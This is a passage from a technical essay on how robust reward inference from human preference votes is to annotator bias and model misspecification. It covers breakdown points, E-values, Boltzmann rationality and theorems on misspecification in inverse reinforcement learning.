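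The E-value answers a different question, and it needs more than one pair of answers. Imagine many pairs in which one answer cites its sources and the other doesn't, and annotators choose the one with citations 70% of the time. An answer's chance of winning is then 0.7 with citations and 0.3 without, a risk ratio of 2.33. Putting that into the formula of VanderWeele and Ding gives

$$E = 2.33 + \sqrt{2.33 \times 1.33} \approx 4.1$$

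Here the hidden factor is a nuisance feature that tends to accompany citations, such as length. To explain the whole result, length would need a risk ratio of at least 4.1 with both citations and winning. If one ratio were below 4.1, the other would have to be higher.

In practice length would need to be slightly stronger than this, because one answer's win is the other's loss. Let the answer with citations be the longer one in a share p of the pairs, and let annotators choose the longer answer with probability w, regardless of citations. Answers with citations then win with probability pw + (1 − p)(1 − w). Setting this to 0.7 and rearranging gives

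$$(2p - 1)(2w - 1) = 0.4$$

If p and w are equal, both must be 81.6%, and both risk ratios are 0.816/0.184 = 4.4. The equation also implies a version of Cornfield's condition. Since w cannot exceed 100%, a taste for length cannot explain the result unless the answers with citations are longer in at least 70% of the pairs. The developer can check that by counting words. With only one pair, A is always the longer answer, so p = 1 and w only has to be 70%.

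The same formulas give thresholds for other results:

| Votes for A | Odds multiplier | Votes to discard | Votes to reverse | E-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 1.22 | 10% | 5% | 1.7 |
| 60% | 1.50 | 20% | 10% | 2.4 |
| 70% | 2.33 | 40% | 20% | 4.1 |
| 80% | 4.00 | 60% | 30% | 7.5 |
| 90% | 9.00 | 80% | 40% | 17.5 |

All of these take indifference between two answers as the null. A developer who has to pick one answer from several needs a different null, because the conclusion fails as soon as the best action changes. If a third answer, C, loses to A by only 56% to 44%, a bias that multiplies A's odds by 1.27 would account for A's whole lead over C, so the conclusion that A is the best answer is much more fragile than the conclusion that A is better than B. The null can also depend on cost. If A is expensive to produce and worth using only when at least 60% of people prefer it to B,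 the bias only has to account for the difference between odds of 1.5 and 2.33, a factor of 1.56.

### Why the numbers differ

A breakdown point of 20% may sound fragile and an E-value of 4.1 may sound robust, but both come from the same 70%. An equation from Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, helps to explain this. They suggest that stressful annotation work may change what annotators favour. Let f be the share of votes that annotators cast in the altered state, and let d be the amount by which that state raises the probability of choosing A. If annotators would otherwise be indifferent, A's share of the votes is

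$$0.5 + f d$$

so the developer's 70% requires fd = 0.2. If the bias affects everyone equally, f is 1 and each annotator's probability of choosing A rises from 50% to 70%, which corresponds to the odds multiplier of 2.33. If affected annotators always choose A, d is 0.5, its largest possible value, and f is 40%, the share of votes to discard. The product fd is the share of votes that the bias moves from B to A, which is the 20% to reverse. So 40% of annotators can ignore the content while only 20% of the votes are wrong, because half of those annotators would have chosen A anyway.

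The E-value is larger because it describes two steps: citations go with length, and length increases votes. Each step is imperfect, so each has to be stronger than the 2.33 they produce together.

All four thresholds rise with A's share of the votes, so they rank comparisons in the same order. The choice of scale matters more when the developer looks for evidence of the amount of bias. The developer could swap the answers' positions on the screen to measure how much position changes the odds. Logs of reading time could suggest how many annotators vote without reading. To estimate how many votes are wrong, the developer could ask careful judges to repeat the comparisons. *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions* (2025) had four annotators judge pairs from a public Anthropic dataset again without seeing the original votes. The results suggested that biases towards length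 and sycophancy are not uncommon, but the exercise was designed to test a method for finding biased votes, so it doesn't give their share of the whole dataset.

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk have no direct measurement of f or d for preference data either. Their largest illustrative bias combines f = 20% with d = 15 percentage points, which moves an even split to 53%. Moving an even split to the developer's 70% would take a shift almost seven times as large.

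Shared working conditions could still weaken the result in another way, by making annotators' votes resemble each other. In the paper's example, 1,000 annotators work in groups of 200, with a correlation of 0.1 within each group, and provide as much information as about 48 independent annotators. The 95% confidence interval around 70% runs from about 67% to 73% with 1,000 independent votes, and from about 57% to 83% with 48. The odds multiplier that would bring the lower end of the interval to 50% therefore falls from about 2.0 to 1.3, although the multiplier that would bring the 70% estimate itself to 50% is still 2.33.

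### Why β cannot be the sensitivity parameter for one comparison

The parameter β represents imperfect rationality in the standard model, but it is a poor choice here because, for a single comparison, a wrong β changes only the size of the reward gap. For the developer's votes, the gap is 0.85/β, which is positive for every positive β. At β = 0, no difference in reward could produce a 70% majority.

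*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) gives the same arithmetic in the other direction. Doubling the noise is equivalent to halving every difference in reward, so annotators who labeled a pair correctly 90% of the time would label it correctly 75% of the time. More noise would bring that figure closer to 50%, but never below it. If the developer's annotators were twice as noisy as a careful group with the same preferences, the careful group would choose A about 84% of the time.

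Only a negative β would reverse the preference. *Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback* (2025) allows this for inexpert or adversarial annotators. But a person with a negative β tends to choose the answer they like less, so this is a systematic bias expressed as a value of β. For sequences of decisions, Skalse and Abate (2023) prove a stronger result in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. If the inferred reward must rank every policy (a rule for how to act) correctly, the Boltzmann model tolerates no misspecification except a wrong β.

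A wrong β still matters when the size of the preference matters. Developers usually train a chatbot to score highly while penalising it for departing from its original behaviour. If the penalty has strength λ, ideal training multiplies the odds of producing A rather than B by exp(gap/λ). With λ = 0.5, a gap of 0.85 multiplies the odds by 5.4, and doubling the gap raises that factor to about 30. A developer who gets β wrong may therefore push the chatbot towards A too weakly or too strongly, but will not push it towards B.

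### When noise does matter

Noise can reverse a conclusion about a group if people who disagree differ in how noisily they choose. Suppose 42% of annotators prefer A and read carefully, so they almost always choose it. The other 58% prefer B by just as much, but they are in a hurry and choose B only 52% of the time. A then receives about 70% of the votes, 42% from its supporters and 28% from people who prefer B, even though most annotators prefer B and nobody is biased towards A.

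Statisticians often handle this by giving each annotator a separate β. Liu and colleagues point out that this still describes a person's rationality with the same number in every context. Some newer models let β vary with the type of question or the annotator's characteristics. To use any of these models, the developer must know who cast each vote, or at least something about that person.

Differences in the strength of people's preferences can cause a similar problem even if everyone chooses perfectly. If 70% of people prefer A by 1 unit of reward and 30% prefer B by 5 units, A wins 70% of the votes but B has the higher average reward (0.7 × 1 − 0.3 × 5 = −0.8). *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) proves that when there are at least two types of user, learning the ranking by average reward requires information about the annotators as well as their votes. This problem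 overturns the developer's conclusion if it was that A gives people more of what they want on average, but not if it was only that most people prefer A.

The same arithmetic applies to one person whose feelings vary from day to day. Someone who slightly favours A on most days and strongly favours B on the others will usually choose A, although B may be better for them on average. The Boltzmann model rules out this kind of lopsided noise. *Recovering Preferences When Choices Are Noisy* (2018) notes that analysts cannot infer preferences from noisy choices without assumptions about the noise, and shows that response times can help. People generally decide faster when they feel strongly, so if votes for B came much faster than votes for A, the developer would have some reason to doubt that A was better. The paper gives a condition on the distribution of response times under which choices reveal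 preferences without an assumption about the noise in utility.

Noise also matters when it differs between kinds of question. Suppose a developer finds that annotators choose the friendlier of two equally accurate answers 70% of the time, and the more accurate of two equally friendly answers 60% of the time. With the same β for both, friendliness is worth 0.85 and accuracy 0.41, so the developer would choose a friendly answer with an error over a cold one without it. But accuracy may be harder to judge than tone. If β is lower for comparisons of accuracy, the value of accuracy is larger than 0.41, and it exceeds that of friendliness when β for tone is more than 0.85/0.41 ≈ 2.1 times β for accuracy. Here the ratio of the two βs can serve as a sensitivity parameter, with a breakdown point of 2.1.

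### Nuisance features and irrational choosers

The citations example directly applies causal sensitivity analysis. The developer asks how citations affect votes, and length is an ordinary confounder because it accompanies citations and also affects votes, even if the annotators are perfectly rational.

Kobalczyk and van der Schaar formalize this causal problem. The prompt and the two answers are the treatment, the vote is the outcome, and each annotator has a potential vote for every pair they could have seen. Vote shares then have a causal interpretation if the pairs people see are unrelated to how they would vote, and if every pair has some chance of appearing. The first condition can fail when users write their own prompts. In practice, the second requires only that every combination of relevant features can appear, but some combinations are rare. For instance, complete answers are rarely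 short, so the votes contain little information about how much people would like an answer that was both complete and short.

Experiments can deal with this kind of confounding. Assigning prompts at random breaks the link between who is asking and what they see, and shortening A to the length of B separates length from everything else. If A's share then falls from 70% to 50%, length accounted for its whole lead.

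That result would not show whether the original votes were mistakes. The annotators may have wanted the extra detail, in which case the developer has edited out something they value. Or the longer answer may only have looked more authoritative. Both explanations can predict the same votes on every pair, so randomising the pairs does not distinguish between them. The measures carry over only by analogy here, because the hidden factor is in the annotator's own judgement and the developer wants to know what the annotator would choose without it. The algebra still gives an odds multiplier of 2.33, but the experiment that would settle the causal question would not show what the annotators prefer.

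### Limits on how a decision-maker behaves

The closest formal analogue to a limit on irrationality comes from research on learning better decision rules from records of past decisions. In *Confounding-Robust Policy Improvement*, Kallus and Zhou (2018) consider doctors who choose treatments partly on information that the records don't contain. In their main example, observational data suggested that hormone replacement therapy reduced coronary heart disease by 40–50%, but a clinical trial stopped giving the hormones early because heart disease increased. Kallus and Zhou use the marginal sensitivity model to limit how much the missing information can affect the doctors' choices, then look for the rule with the largest worst-case improvement over current practice. If the limit is correct, the chosen rule is no worse than current practice, apart from an error that shrinks with more data.

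Their later paper, *Confounding-Robust Policy Evaluation in Infinite-Horizon Reinforcement Learning*, applies the idea to long sequences of decisions. The behaviour policy π gives the probability that the past decision-maker takes action a when the recorded state is s and the unrecorded state is u. The sensitivity parameter Γ limits how much u can matter:

$$\frac{1}{\Gamma} \le \frac{\pi(a \mid s,u)\,/\,[1-\pi(a \mid s,u)]}{\pi(a \mid s)\,/\,[1-\pi(a \mid s)]} \le \Gamma$$

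In one simulation, an agent moves around a small grid with a goal, some hazards and an occasional strong wind. The agent can sense the wind, but the records don't include it. An analyst who sees only the records might mistake some of the agent's moves for errors when they were the best way to avoid the hazards.

To turn this into a limit on irrationality, one can replace π(a | s) with the Boltzmann prediction and let Γ limit how far the demonstrator's odds depart from it. With β = 1, the reward gap between A and B must then lie between 0.85 − ln Γ and 0.85 + ln Γ:

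| Γ | Possible difference in reward between A and B |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.85 |
| 1.5 | 0.44 to 1.25 |
| 2 | 0.15 to 1.54 |
| 2.33 | 0 to 1.69 |
| 3 | −0.25 to 1.95 |

This is partial identification, and the interval reaches indifference at the same 2.33 as before.

But the original method uses information that isn't available in preference inference. The 2018 paper and the later method of Hess and colleagues both assume that the records include the outcome of each treatment. The 2020 paper assumes that the reward is a known function of the recorded state. The hidden factor makes it harder to work out how often a new policy would reach each state, but the analyst knows what each state is worth. In another of the simulations, the two states are worth 1 and 2, so the average reward of any policy must be between 1 and 2, however large Γ is. In preference inference, the reward is unknown, and the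 possible gap between A and B grows without limit as Γ rises.

The reference point is also harder to estimate for irrationality than for confounding. For confounding, an analyst with enough data can estimate π(a | s) by counting how often the decision-maker took each action. For irrationality, the reference point is the Boltzmann prediction, which depends on the reward the analyst is trying to infer, so counting actions cannot show how far the demonstrator departed from it.

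The 2020 paper also assumes that past actions do not influence the hidden factor. Without a restriction like this, its bounds might have to be "exponentially conservative". Human biases often violate the assumption, since people get tired, form habits and give in to temptation after resisting it. Small errors can also accumulate over a demonstration. If each of ten actions can be 1.2 times as likely as the model predicts, the whole sequence can be about six times as likely. A value of Γ that looks modest for one choice may therefore allow a great deal of irrationality over a day's behaviour.

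### What counts as a mistake

The analogy is weakest in how it defines the hidden factor. Somebody could in principle measure a confounder, as geneticists eventually did with a gene of the kind Fisher had suggested. But to call a vote a mistake, the developer needs a standard for what the annotator really wants.

Some influences on annotators are measurable. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk propose checking whether votes drift with time on task and with recent exposure to distressing prompts. They predict that annotators under strain will favour answers that offer immediate and unconditional validation. If an audit confirmed this, the developer would know the hidden variable and the size of its effect, but would still have to decide whose votes to trust. Rested annotators may not be the better choice, because many people who ask a chatbot for support are distressed themselves.

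Consistency is one possible standard. Ghafouri and colleagues found an annotator who gave the maximum harm rating of 100 to a request for help with overriding a nuclear reactor's safety controls, and 0 to a similar request worded differently. At least one of those ratings must be wrong if the annotator has a stable view of such requests. Most people would say the 0 is wrong, but a consistency test can't show that. It also misses errors that people repeat. An annotator who takes "helpful" to mean informative, when the developer meant emotionally supportive, could pass every consistency test while judging the wrong quality.

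In other cases an annotator may have no settled preference to get wrong. One annotator rated a chatbot's neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model at 87 once and 54 another time. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest that the answer may have seemed balanced the first time and evasive the second, and both are reasonable views. They call this a constructed preference, one that a person forms while answering. They distinguish it from a non-attitude, where the person has no preference and answers only because the task requires it. Another annotator rated the same exchange of greetings at 10, 50 and 100. Of 44 cases in which an annotator's scores for identical content differed by at least 15 points, the researchers classified 25 as non-attitudes and 14 as constructed preferences. The classification depends partly on their judgement about which content gives people a reason to have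 a preference. When an annotator has no preference, a breakdown point has little meaning, because there is no true preference for a bias to reverse.

Another possible standard is the majority. Bukharin and colleagues estimate the reward and each vote's bias together, assuming that only a small share of votes are biased. They prove that, under this assumption, the inferred reward can be about as accurate as one from clean data. Their method makes the largest corrections to votes that contradict the fitted ranking, which makes sense if errors are rare. But if 40% of annotators chose A for its length, the votes that contradict the ranking are the 30% for B, all of which came from people who read the answers.

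An analyst could also define a mistake as a vote that the annotator would change after careful thought. This is probably closest to what most people mean by the word, but whether the annotator would change the vote may depend on how much time and information they get, and few datasets record reconsidered votes.

These disagreements affect how much bias is plausible, but not how much would overturn the conclusion. Suppose 70 of 100 annotators chose A, 40 of them for its length. If all 40 were mistaken, discarding their votes leaves an even split. If half of the 40 would still want the longer answer after thinking about it, only 20 votes are mistaken, and A keeps 50 of the remaining 80, or 62.5%. Two developers can disagree about whether length is a good reason to prefer an answer and still agree that the conclusion fails once mistaken votes for A make up 40% of the total.

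## What the theorems say about small errors in the model of the human

Each threshold for the developer's 70% assumes one kind of irrationality, such as a pull towards the longer answer or a share of annotators who vote without reading. If people could be irrational in any way, a 70% vote for A would be compatible with any preference, and the breakdown point would be zero. Several theorems help show how much an analyst must assume for small errors in the behavioural model to cause only small errors in the inferred reward.

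### Behaviour alone does not separate wants from mistakes

In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) model a person as a reward function and a planner, the rule that turns any reward function into behaviour. The planner contains all of the person's rationality and biases. The analyst has to infer both the reward function and the planner from behaviour alone. Armstrong and Mindermann consider the easiest case, in which the analyst already knows exactly what the person would do in every situation.

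For any behaviour and any reward function, some planner produces that behaviour from that reward function, because a planner can ignore the reward function entirely. Suppose a woman orders tea every morning. She may like tea and choose what she likes best, hate tea and choose what she hates most, or not care what she drinks and order tea automatically. All three explanations predict her orders perfectly. Armstrong and Mindermann call the general versions of these explanations degenerate, since they treat everything a person does as exactly right, exactly wrong, or unrelated to any goal.

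This matters for a robot that tries to serve her. If R is the reward function with the widest gap between the best and worst possible results, and M is that gap, then whatever the robot does, its shortfalls from the best result under R and under the opposite reward, −R, add up to M. At least one of them is therefore M/2 or more. Her behaviour rules out neither reward, so the robot cannot be sure of keeping its loss below M/2, half of the worst possible loss.

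Armstrong and Mindermann's main result is that choosing the simplest explanation, as scientists often do when theories fit equally well, doesn't help here. They measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces a full description of something. Running a planner on a reward function produces the behaviour with very little extra code, so no explanation can be much simpler than the behaviour itself. The degenerate explanations add only a line or two to a description of the behaviour, so their complexity is close to the minimum.

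The explanation people would endorse is probably longer, because it has to specify which choices were mistakes and how large each mistake was. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers changed what they would pay for goods. A complete explanation would have to include the strength of this bias and the reason it seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. People also disagree about which choices are rational, and sometimes change their minds after hearing an argument, so the endorsed explanation contains information that isn't in the behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that the endorsed explanation is longer, and their support for this is qualitative.

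The theorems show that simplicity cannot distinguish a reward function from its opposite. If the analyst negates both the correct reward and the correct planner, the two minus signs cancel, so the behaviour stays the same, and the program describing the pair is barely longer.

The proof depends on the choice of programming language, because that choice affects how long a program is. Somebody could design a language in which the correct explanation is a single character. Armstrong and Mindermann exclude such languages by requiring a "reasonable" one, which can express operations like negation briefly, but they acknowledge that nobody has settled what makes a language reasonable.

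The result shows that the breakdown point depends heavily on how the analyst measures irrationality. If the measure is the length of its description, the breakdown point is practically zero, because two minus signs are enough to reverse every inferred preference. If the measure is distance from Boltzmann rationality, the same reversal is very large, because someone predicted to choose A 99% of the time would have to choose it 1% of the time. The analyst can therefore get a breakdown point above zero, but only by making an assumption about people that cannot be learned from the data. Armstrong and Mindermann call these normative assumptions. They point out that people must share many of these assumptions, because people often agree about when somebody is being irrational.

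### A tiny error that ruins the inference

Hong and colleagues make such an assumption at the outset. They fix a model of the human, usually Boltzmann rationality, and study a demonstrator who departs from it slightly. They measure the departure by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. If the demonstrator chooses action a with probability P(a) and the model predicts Q(a), the divergence is

$$D_{KL}(P\,\|\,Q) = \sum_a P(a)\,\ln\frac{P(a)}{Q(a)}$$

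The KL divergence between the demonstrator's actual choices and the model's predictions is zero when the two agree, and it grows as the demonstrator more often makes choices to which the model assigns low probability. If annotators choose A 70% of the time and the model predicts 50%, the divergence is 0.7 ln(0.7/0.5) + 0.3 ln(0.3/0.5) = 0.082.

The negative result applies to continuous actions, such as how hard to press a pedal. For any assumed model of the human and any dataset, a demonstrator can diverge from the model by an arbitrarily small amount and still have a true reward that is far from the inferred one.

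In their example, the demonstrator picks a number between 0 and 1, and a parameter θ determines whether low or high numbers pay better. The analyst sees a single choice, the number 1, and infers that θ is close to 1. In fact θ is close to 0, and demonstrators with such a low θ greatly overrate a tiny interval around 1, which multiplies their relative chance of choosing a number there by a billion. Narrowing the interval can make the divergence arbitrarily small.

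The same narrowness makes the example improbable. At a divergence of 0.01, the demonstrator would choose a number in that interval only about once in 2,000 attempts, so the analyst would hardly ever see the misleading choice. Hong and colleagues describe the construction as adversarial because it puts the bias on exactly the actions in the dataset. The theorem also slightly overstates the damage. It puts the squared error above half of the largest possible value, but if the estimate is in the middle of the range, the squared error can be at most a quarter of that value.

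Such a quirk cannot occur in votes between two answers, because a divergence of 0.01 can change the vote by at most about 7 percentage points. That is far too little to account for the developer's 70%.

### A bound that gives a threshold

Hong and colleagues also prove a positive result under a condition called strong log-concavity. The analyst picks the reward that makes the observed choices most probable. Under this condition, the log of that probability falls away from its peak at least as steeply as a parabola with curvature c. The expected squared error in the inferred reward θ̂ is then at most

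$$\mathbb{E}\,\|\hat\theta - \theta^*\|^2 \;\le\; \frac{2}{c}\,\mathbb{E}_s\big[D_{KL}\big]$$

where θ\* is the true reward, and the right-hand side averages the divergence over the situations the demonstrator encounters.

With unlimited data, moving a distance d away from the inferred reward, which is the best-fitting one, lowers the model's average log-probability by at least cd²/2. At the true reward, that average falls short of the best any model could achieve by exactly the divergence. So if the true reward is a distance d from the inferred one, the divergence is at least cd²/2.

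The bound can be turned into a threshold. If the conclusion changes when the reward moves by a distance D, the divergence has to reach about

$$\frac{c\,D^2}{2}$$

before the conclusion fails. For the developer's votes, D is the gap of 0.847 between A and B. The curvature of the Bradley–Terry model at a vote share p is p(1 − p), which is at least 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21 if the true gap lies between −0.847 and 0.847. The threshold is 0.21 × 0.847²/2 = 0.075. The exact divergence needed to turn an even split into 70% is the 0.082 calculated above, so in this case the bound is only slightly too cautious.

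The bound becomes much more conservative when the analyst considers a wider range of rewards, because c has to hold across the whole range. If gaps of up to 3 are possible in either direction, which allows majorities of up to 95%, c drops to 0.045 and the threshold to 0.016. If the gap could be any size, c is zero and the bound gives no threshold.

The bound also limits an average over datasets, so if the divergence is half of the threshold, up to half of all datasets could still produce an error of D or more. The bound excludes ordinary sampling error, because Hong and colleagues define the true reward as the one that would fit the dataset best under the correct model. They also assume that only one reward fits best, although several rewards often fit a demonstration equally well.

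Strong log-concavity can fail even in simple settings. Hong and colleagues describe a grid of nine squares in which moving up is the best action when θ is between 0 and 4 or between 6 and 10, but not between 4 and 6. Someone who moves up might have a low θ or a high one, and a small error in the model could switch the analyst's estimate from one to the other. They warn that an analyst who relied on the bound when the condition failed could make a catastrophic error without noticing.

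The analyst also has to translate a particular bias into a divergence. One of the biases Hong and colleagues translate is myopia, which they represent by a discount factor γ, the number by which a person multiplies the value of a reward for each step of delay. If the analyst assumes γ̃ and the true factor is γ\*, the divergence is at most

$$\frac{2\,|A|\,R_{max}}{(1-\tilde\gamma)(1-\gamma^*)}\;|\tilde\gamma - \gamma^*|$$

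where |A| is the number of actions and R_max is the largest reward. This is reassuring in form, because a smaller error in the discount factor gives a smaller bound, but the numbers are often too large to be useful. With two actions, rewards of up to 1, an assumed factor of 0.95 and a true factor of 0.94, the divergence could be as high as 13. To guarantee a divergence below 0.075, the analyst would have to know the discount factor to within about 0.00005.

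### Guarantees that cover every reward

Skalse and Abate object to measuring errors by the distance between reward parameters. Doubling every reward can move the parameters a long way without changing any preference. Two rewards can also be very close but support opposite conclusions, as when one favours A by 0.001 and the other favours B by 0.001.

They use the STARC distance instead. To calculate it, the analyst removes the parts of each reward function that don't affect how it ranks policies, rescales what is left to length 1, and takes half the distance between the two results. The STARC distance is 0 if the two reward functions rank all policies identically and 1 if they rank them in opposite orders. A distance of 0.5 means the two rescaled rewards are 60 degrees apart. Up to constant factors, a small STARC distance is necessary and sufficient for a small worst-case loss from optimising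 one reward in place of the other. For a single choice between A and B, the distance is 0 if both rewards favour the same answer and 1 if they favour different ones.

Suppose the analyst assumes a behavioural model f, but the demonstrator follows a different model g. Skalse and Abate call f ε-robust to g if the inferred reward is always within ε of the true one. The definition also requires that f would be accurate to within ε if it were correct, and that g never produces behaviour that f treats as impossible. The guarantee fails if even one reward function leads to an error larger than ε.

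As with the developer's votes, a wrong β alone doesn't change the ranking, so the STARC distance is zero. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, explain why this is likely to hold for other models too. If behaviour changes smoothly with the reward and is not the same for every reward, it must depend on the size of the rewards. Size doesn't affect the ranking of policies, so a mistake about size doesn't change it either.

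The Boltzmann model tolerates much more misspecification if the analyst only needs to find the best policies. Skalse and Abate (2023) prove that the model still identifies these policies if the demonstrator takes the best actions more often than any others and takes every action at least occasionally, no matter how the remaining choices are spread. A model that assumes perfect optimality tolerates no misspecification, even by this weaker standard.

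Other errors break the guarantee however small they are. The 2024 work on sensitivity proves that no model in which behaviour changes continuously with the reward is robust to small changes in the observed policy, for any ε below 1. For example, in a vote between A and B, A might get 50.1% if people slightly prefer it and 49.9% if they slightly prefer B, so opposite preferences can produce almost the same behaviour.

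Ruling out small rewards doesn't solve this. Rewards of 10.001 for A and 10 for B are both large, but the choice depends only on the difference between them, which is still tiny. The theorem is correct, but it is no more alarming than the fact that a weak confounder can explain away a weak association.

More surprisingly, Skalse and Abate proved in 2024 that a small error in the discount factor can leave the analyst with a ranking of policies that isn't even roughly right. For the three standard models, any error in the discount factor allows a STARC distance of at least 0.5, provided that actions make some difference to what happens next. In 2023, Skalse and Abate had shown that such an error can prevent the analyst from finding exactly the right ranking, but they had presumed that a small error would leave it roughly right.

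The proof adds something like a loan to the reward. Suppose the demonstrator's true discount factor is 0.94, and one route gives an extra reward of 940 at the first step but subtracts 1,000 at the next. To the demonstrator this is worth 940 − 0.94 × 1,000 = 0, so it doesn't affect their behaviour. At the analyst's factor of 0.95 it is worth 940 − 950 = −10, which could easily outweigh the rest of the route's reward.

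The loan could also be reversed, which would make it worth +10. Large enough loans give two possible true rewards that lead to identical behaviour but rank policies in almost opposite orders at a discount factor of 0.95. The analyst infers the same reward in both cases, and since the two true rewards are almost 1 apart, the inferred one must be about 0.5 or more from at least one of them. Evaluating policies at the demonstrator's own factor doesn't help, because the analyst then couldn't use the model to detect loans that are fair at 0.95.

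The same problem arises if the analyst is wrong about the dynamics, meaning where each action leads. For example, a demonstrator who moves right on a slippery grid might go straight right, up and right, or down and right with equal probability. If all three outcomes have a reward of 1, the expected reward for moving right is 1. If going straight has a reward of −1 and each diagonal has a reward of 2, the expected reward is still 1, so the demonstrator behaves in the same way. But an analyst who wrongly believes that every move goes straight would calculate the expected reward for moving right as 1 in the first case and −1 in the second.

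Skalse and Abate show that, even with a correct behavioural model, a reward inferred under one discount factor or set of dynamics is not guaranteed to be accurate under another. Two rewards that explain the original behaviour equally well can have a STARC distance as high as 1 after even a slight change in either.

### A discount factor with a finite threshold

A simple case shows how an analyst can still obtain a useful threshold. Suppose a demonstrator takes a reward of 1 now over a reward of θ in ten steps, and the choice isn't a slip. If the discount factor is γ, the delayed reward is worth γ¹⁰θ today, so the choice implies

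$$\theta < \frac{1}{\gamma^{10}}$$

With an assumed factor of γ = 0.95, θ must be below 1.67. The weaker conclusion that θ is below 2 follows from the choice only if γ¹⁰ is at least 0.5, that is, if γ is at least 0.933.

| True discount factor | Value today of 1 in ten steps | What the choice implies |
|---|---|---|
| 0.97 | 0.74 | θ < 1.36 |
| 0.95 | 0.60 | θ < 1.67 |
| 0.94 | 0.54 | θ < 1.86 |
| 0.933 | 0.50 | θ < 2.00 |
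| 0.92 | 0.43 | θ < 2.30 |
| 0.90 | 0.35 | θ < 2.87 |

If the discount factor is below 0.933, θ might still be less than 2, but we can no longer infer this from the choice. The breakdown point is therefore an error of 0.017 in the discount factor. This small error compounds over ten steps and reduces the value of the delayed reward by about a sixth.

The length of the delay makes a large difference. When the conclusion allows θ to be about 20% larger than the limit implied by a factor of 0.95, it holds until the true factor falls to 0.79 if the delay is one step, but fails at 0.947 if the delay is fifty steps. Reporting only the error in γ could therefore mislead readers, and the value of the delayed reward may be easier to judge. Skalse and Abate note that published estimates of how quickly people discount the future vary fairly widely. Unless the analyst has measured this demonstrator's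 patience, a margin of 0.017 per step is not very reassuring.

The threshold is finite because the example allows only two rewards, 1 now and θ later, and only θ is unknown. A small error in γ therefore produces a small error in the limit on θ. The general theorem also allows rewards that work like a hidden loan. Suppose waiting brings an extra reward of x now and a penalty of 1.67x in ten steps. At γ = 0.95 the two cancel, but at γ = 0.94 they add about 0.10x to the value of waiting. If x cannot exceed 1, the error is at most about 0.10. If x can be 1,000, the error can be about 100, and if x has no limit, even a tiny error in γ can produce an arbitrarily large error in the value of waiting.

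Skalse and Abate also note that their negative theorem for discount factors no longer applies if the analyst knows that only one transition (a step from one state to another) carries any reward. That case is trivial, because the discount factor then has no effect on which policy is best. In the ten-step example, the discount factor does affect the choice, but the limit on rewards keeps the damage finite.

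Limiting the rewards would not cover every kind of misspecification. These calculations all assume exponential discounting, in which each step of delay reduces a reward's value by the same proportion. People often discount hyperbolically, as in the donut shop example, and Skalse and Abate leave open whether a similar theorem holds for hyperbolic discounting.

### Reading the negative results

Skalse and Abate consider their results "a serious challenge" to using IRL to find out what people want. Nobody will ever have a perfect model of human behaviour, and the theorems show that an almost perfect one may not be good enough. Hong and colleagues are more hopeful. Their bound suggests that better models of people will lead to better estimates of what people want, and the errors in their experiments also shrank as the model improved.

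The theorems are compatible because they concern different guarantees. Hong and colleagues assume a well-behaved model and a unique best-fitting reward, and they measure errors by distance between parameters. Skalse and Abate drop those assumptions and require the analyst to rank policies correctly for every possible reward. Their criticism of the parameter distance seems right if the goal is to learn which option a person prefers. But it matters less for a single comparison, because the developer can set D to the distance at which the preferred answer changes.

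A developer with one dataset doesn't need a guarantee that covers every possible reward. Epidemiologists have no such guarantee for confounding, and Cornfield and colleagues defended the finding about smoking without one. A small change in the annotators' behaviour could reverse a close vote, but not a 70% vote, which is 20 percentage points away from an even split.

This reply works well against the theorem about small changes in behaviour. It is weaker against the theorems about discount factors and dynamics, because the hidden loans are compatible with the analyst's own dataset. A threshold for that dataset is finite only if the analyst has a reason to rule out large loans. The analyst should therefore report the limit on rewards together with the threshold, since a reader who rejects the limit has no reason to accept the threshold.

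There may often be good reasons for such a limit. A person choosing between a small treat today and a larger one next week is unlikely to be receiving a huge hidden payment that an equally huge charge almost exactly cancels. Skalse and Abate show how to use such knowledge. Suppose the true reward belongs to some plausible set with a probability of 95%, the algorithm picks a reward from that set whenever one fits, and the model is ε-robust within the set. Then the inferred reward is within ε of the true one with a probability of at least 95%. The set could consist of simple rewards, for example. It is hard to choose a set small enough to exclude the loans but large enough to include the person's true reward.

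The problem with discounting doesn't arise for the developer's votes, because annotators compare two finished answers rather than sequences of actions. But the problem that Armstrong and Mindermann identified remains, because the 40% breakdown point depends on the assumption that annotators who read the answers vote for the one they prefer.

### Demonstrators who are still learning

Some mistakes happen because a person is new to a task, and they become rarer with practice. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (May 2026) analyses this case and measures mistakes by regret, the total reward a person loses by not choosing the best option from the start. It considers a learner whose average regret per choice shrinks towards zero, although the early choices may be poor.

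An analyst can find out what such a learner likes best by predicting at each step that it is their previous choice. When the learner faces the same choice each time and rewards differ by at most 1, the analyst's total regret exceeds the learner's by at most 1. But the analyst cannot recover how much the learner values the other options. Someone who chooses the same film genre every evening may enjoy only that genre, or may enjoy all genres equally. They have no regret in either case, and observing more such evenings would not distinguish between the two.

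A limit on total regret can serve as a sensitivity parameter. Suppose a person has chosen between A and B 100 times and picked A 70 times. If B is better by an amount g, the person's total regret is 70g. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and total regret is at most the square root of the number of choices, the limit is 10, so g can be no more than about 0.14. After 10,000 choices with the same split, the limit is 100, and g can be no more than about 0.014. Here more data does help, because the assumption requires mistakes to become rarer.

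The same assumption limits how much better A can be. After 10,000 choices, the person has picked B 3,000 times, so A's advantage can be no more than 100/3,000 = 0.033. Someone who still picks B 30% of the time after so much practice must be almost indifferent between the two. An analyst who assumed Boltzmann rationality with β = 1 would infer an advantage of 0.85 from the same choices.

The paper gives stronger guarantees for a learner whose choices approach Boltzmann rationality. Such a learner still occasionally chooses worse options, and chooses them less often the worse they are, so the analyst can estimate the rewards from the logarithms of the choice frequencies. The average error shrinks as the learner makes more choices. The guarantee is weak if the learner rarely tries some options, and it requires the analyst to know β. The paper sets the discount factor to 1 throughout, so it doesn't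 address hidden loans.

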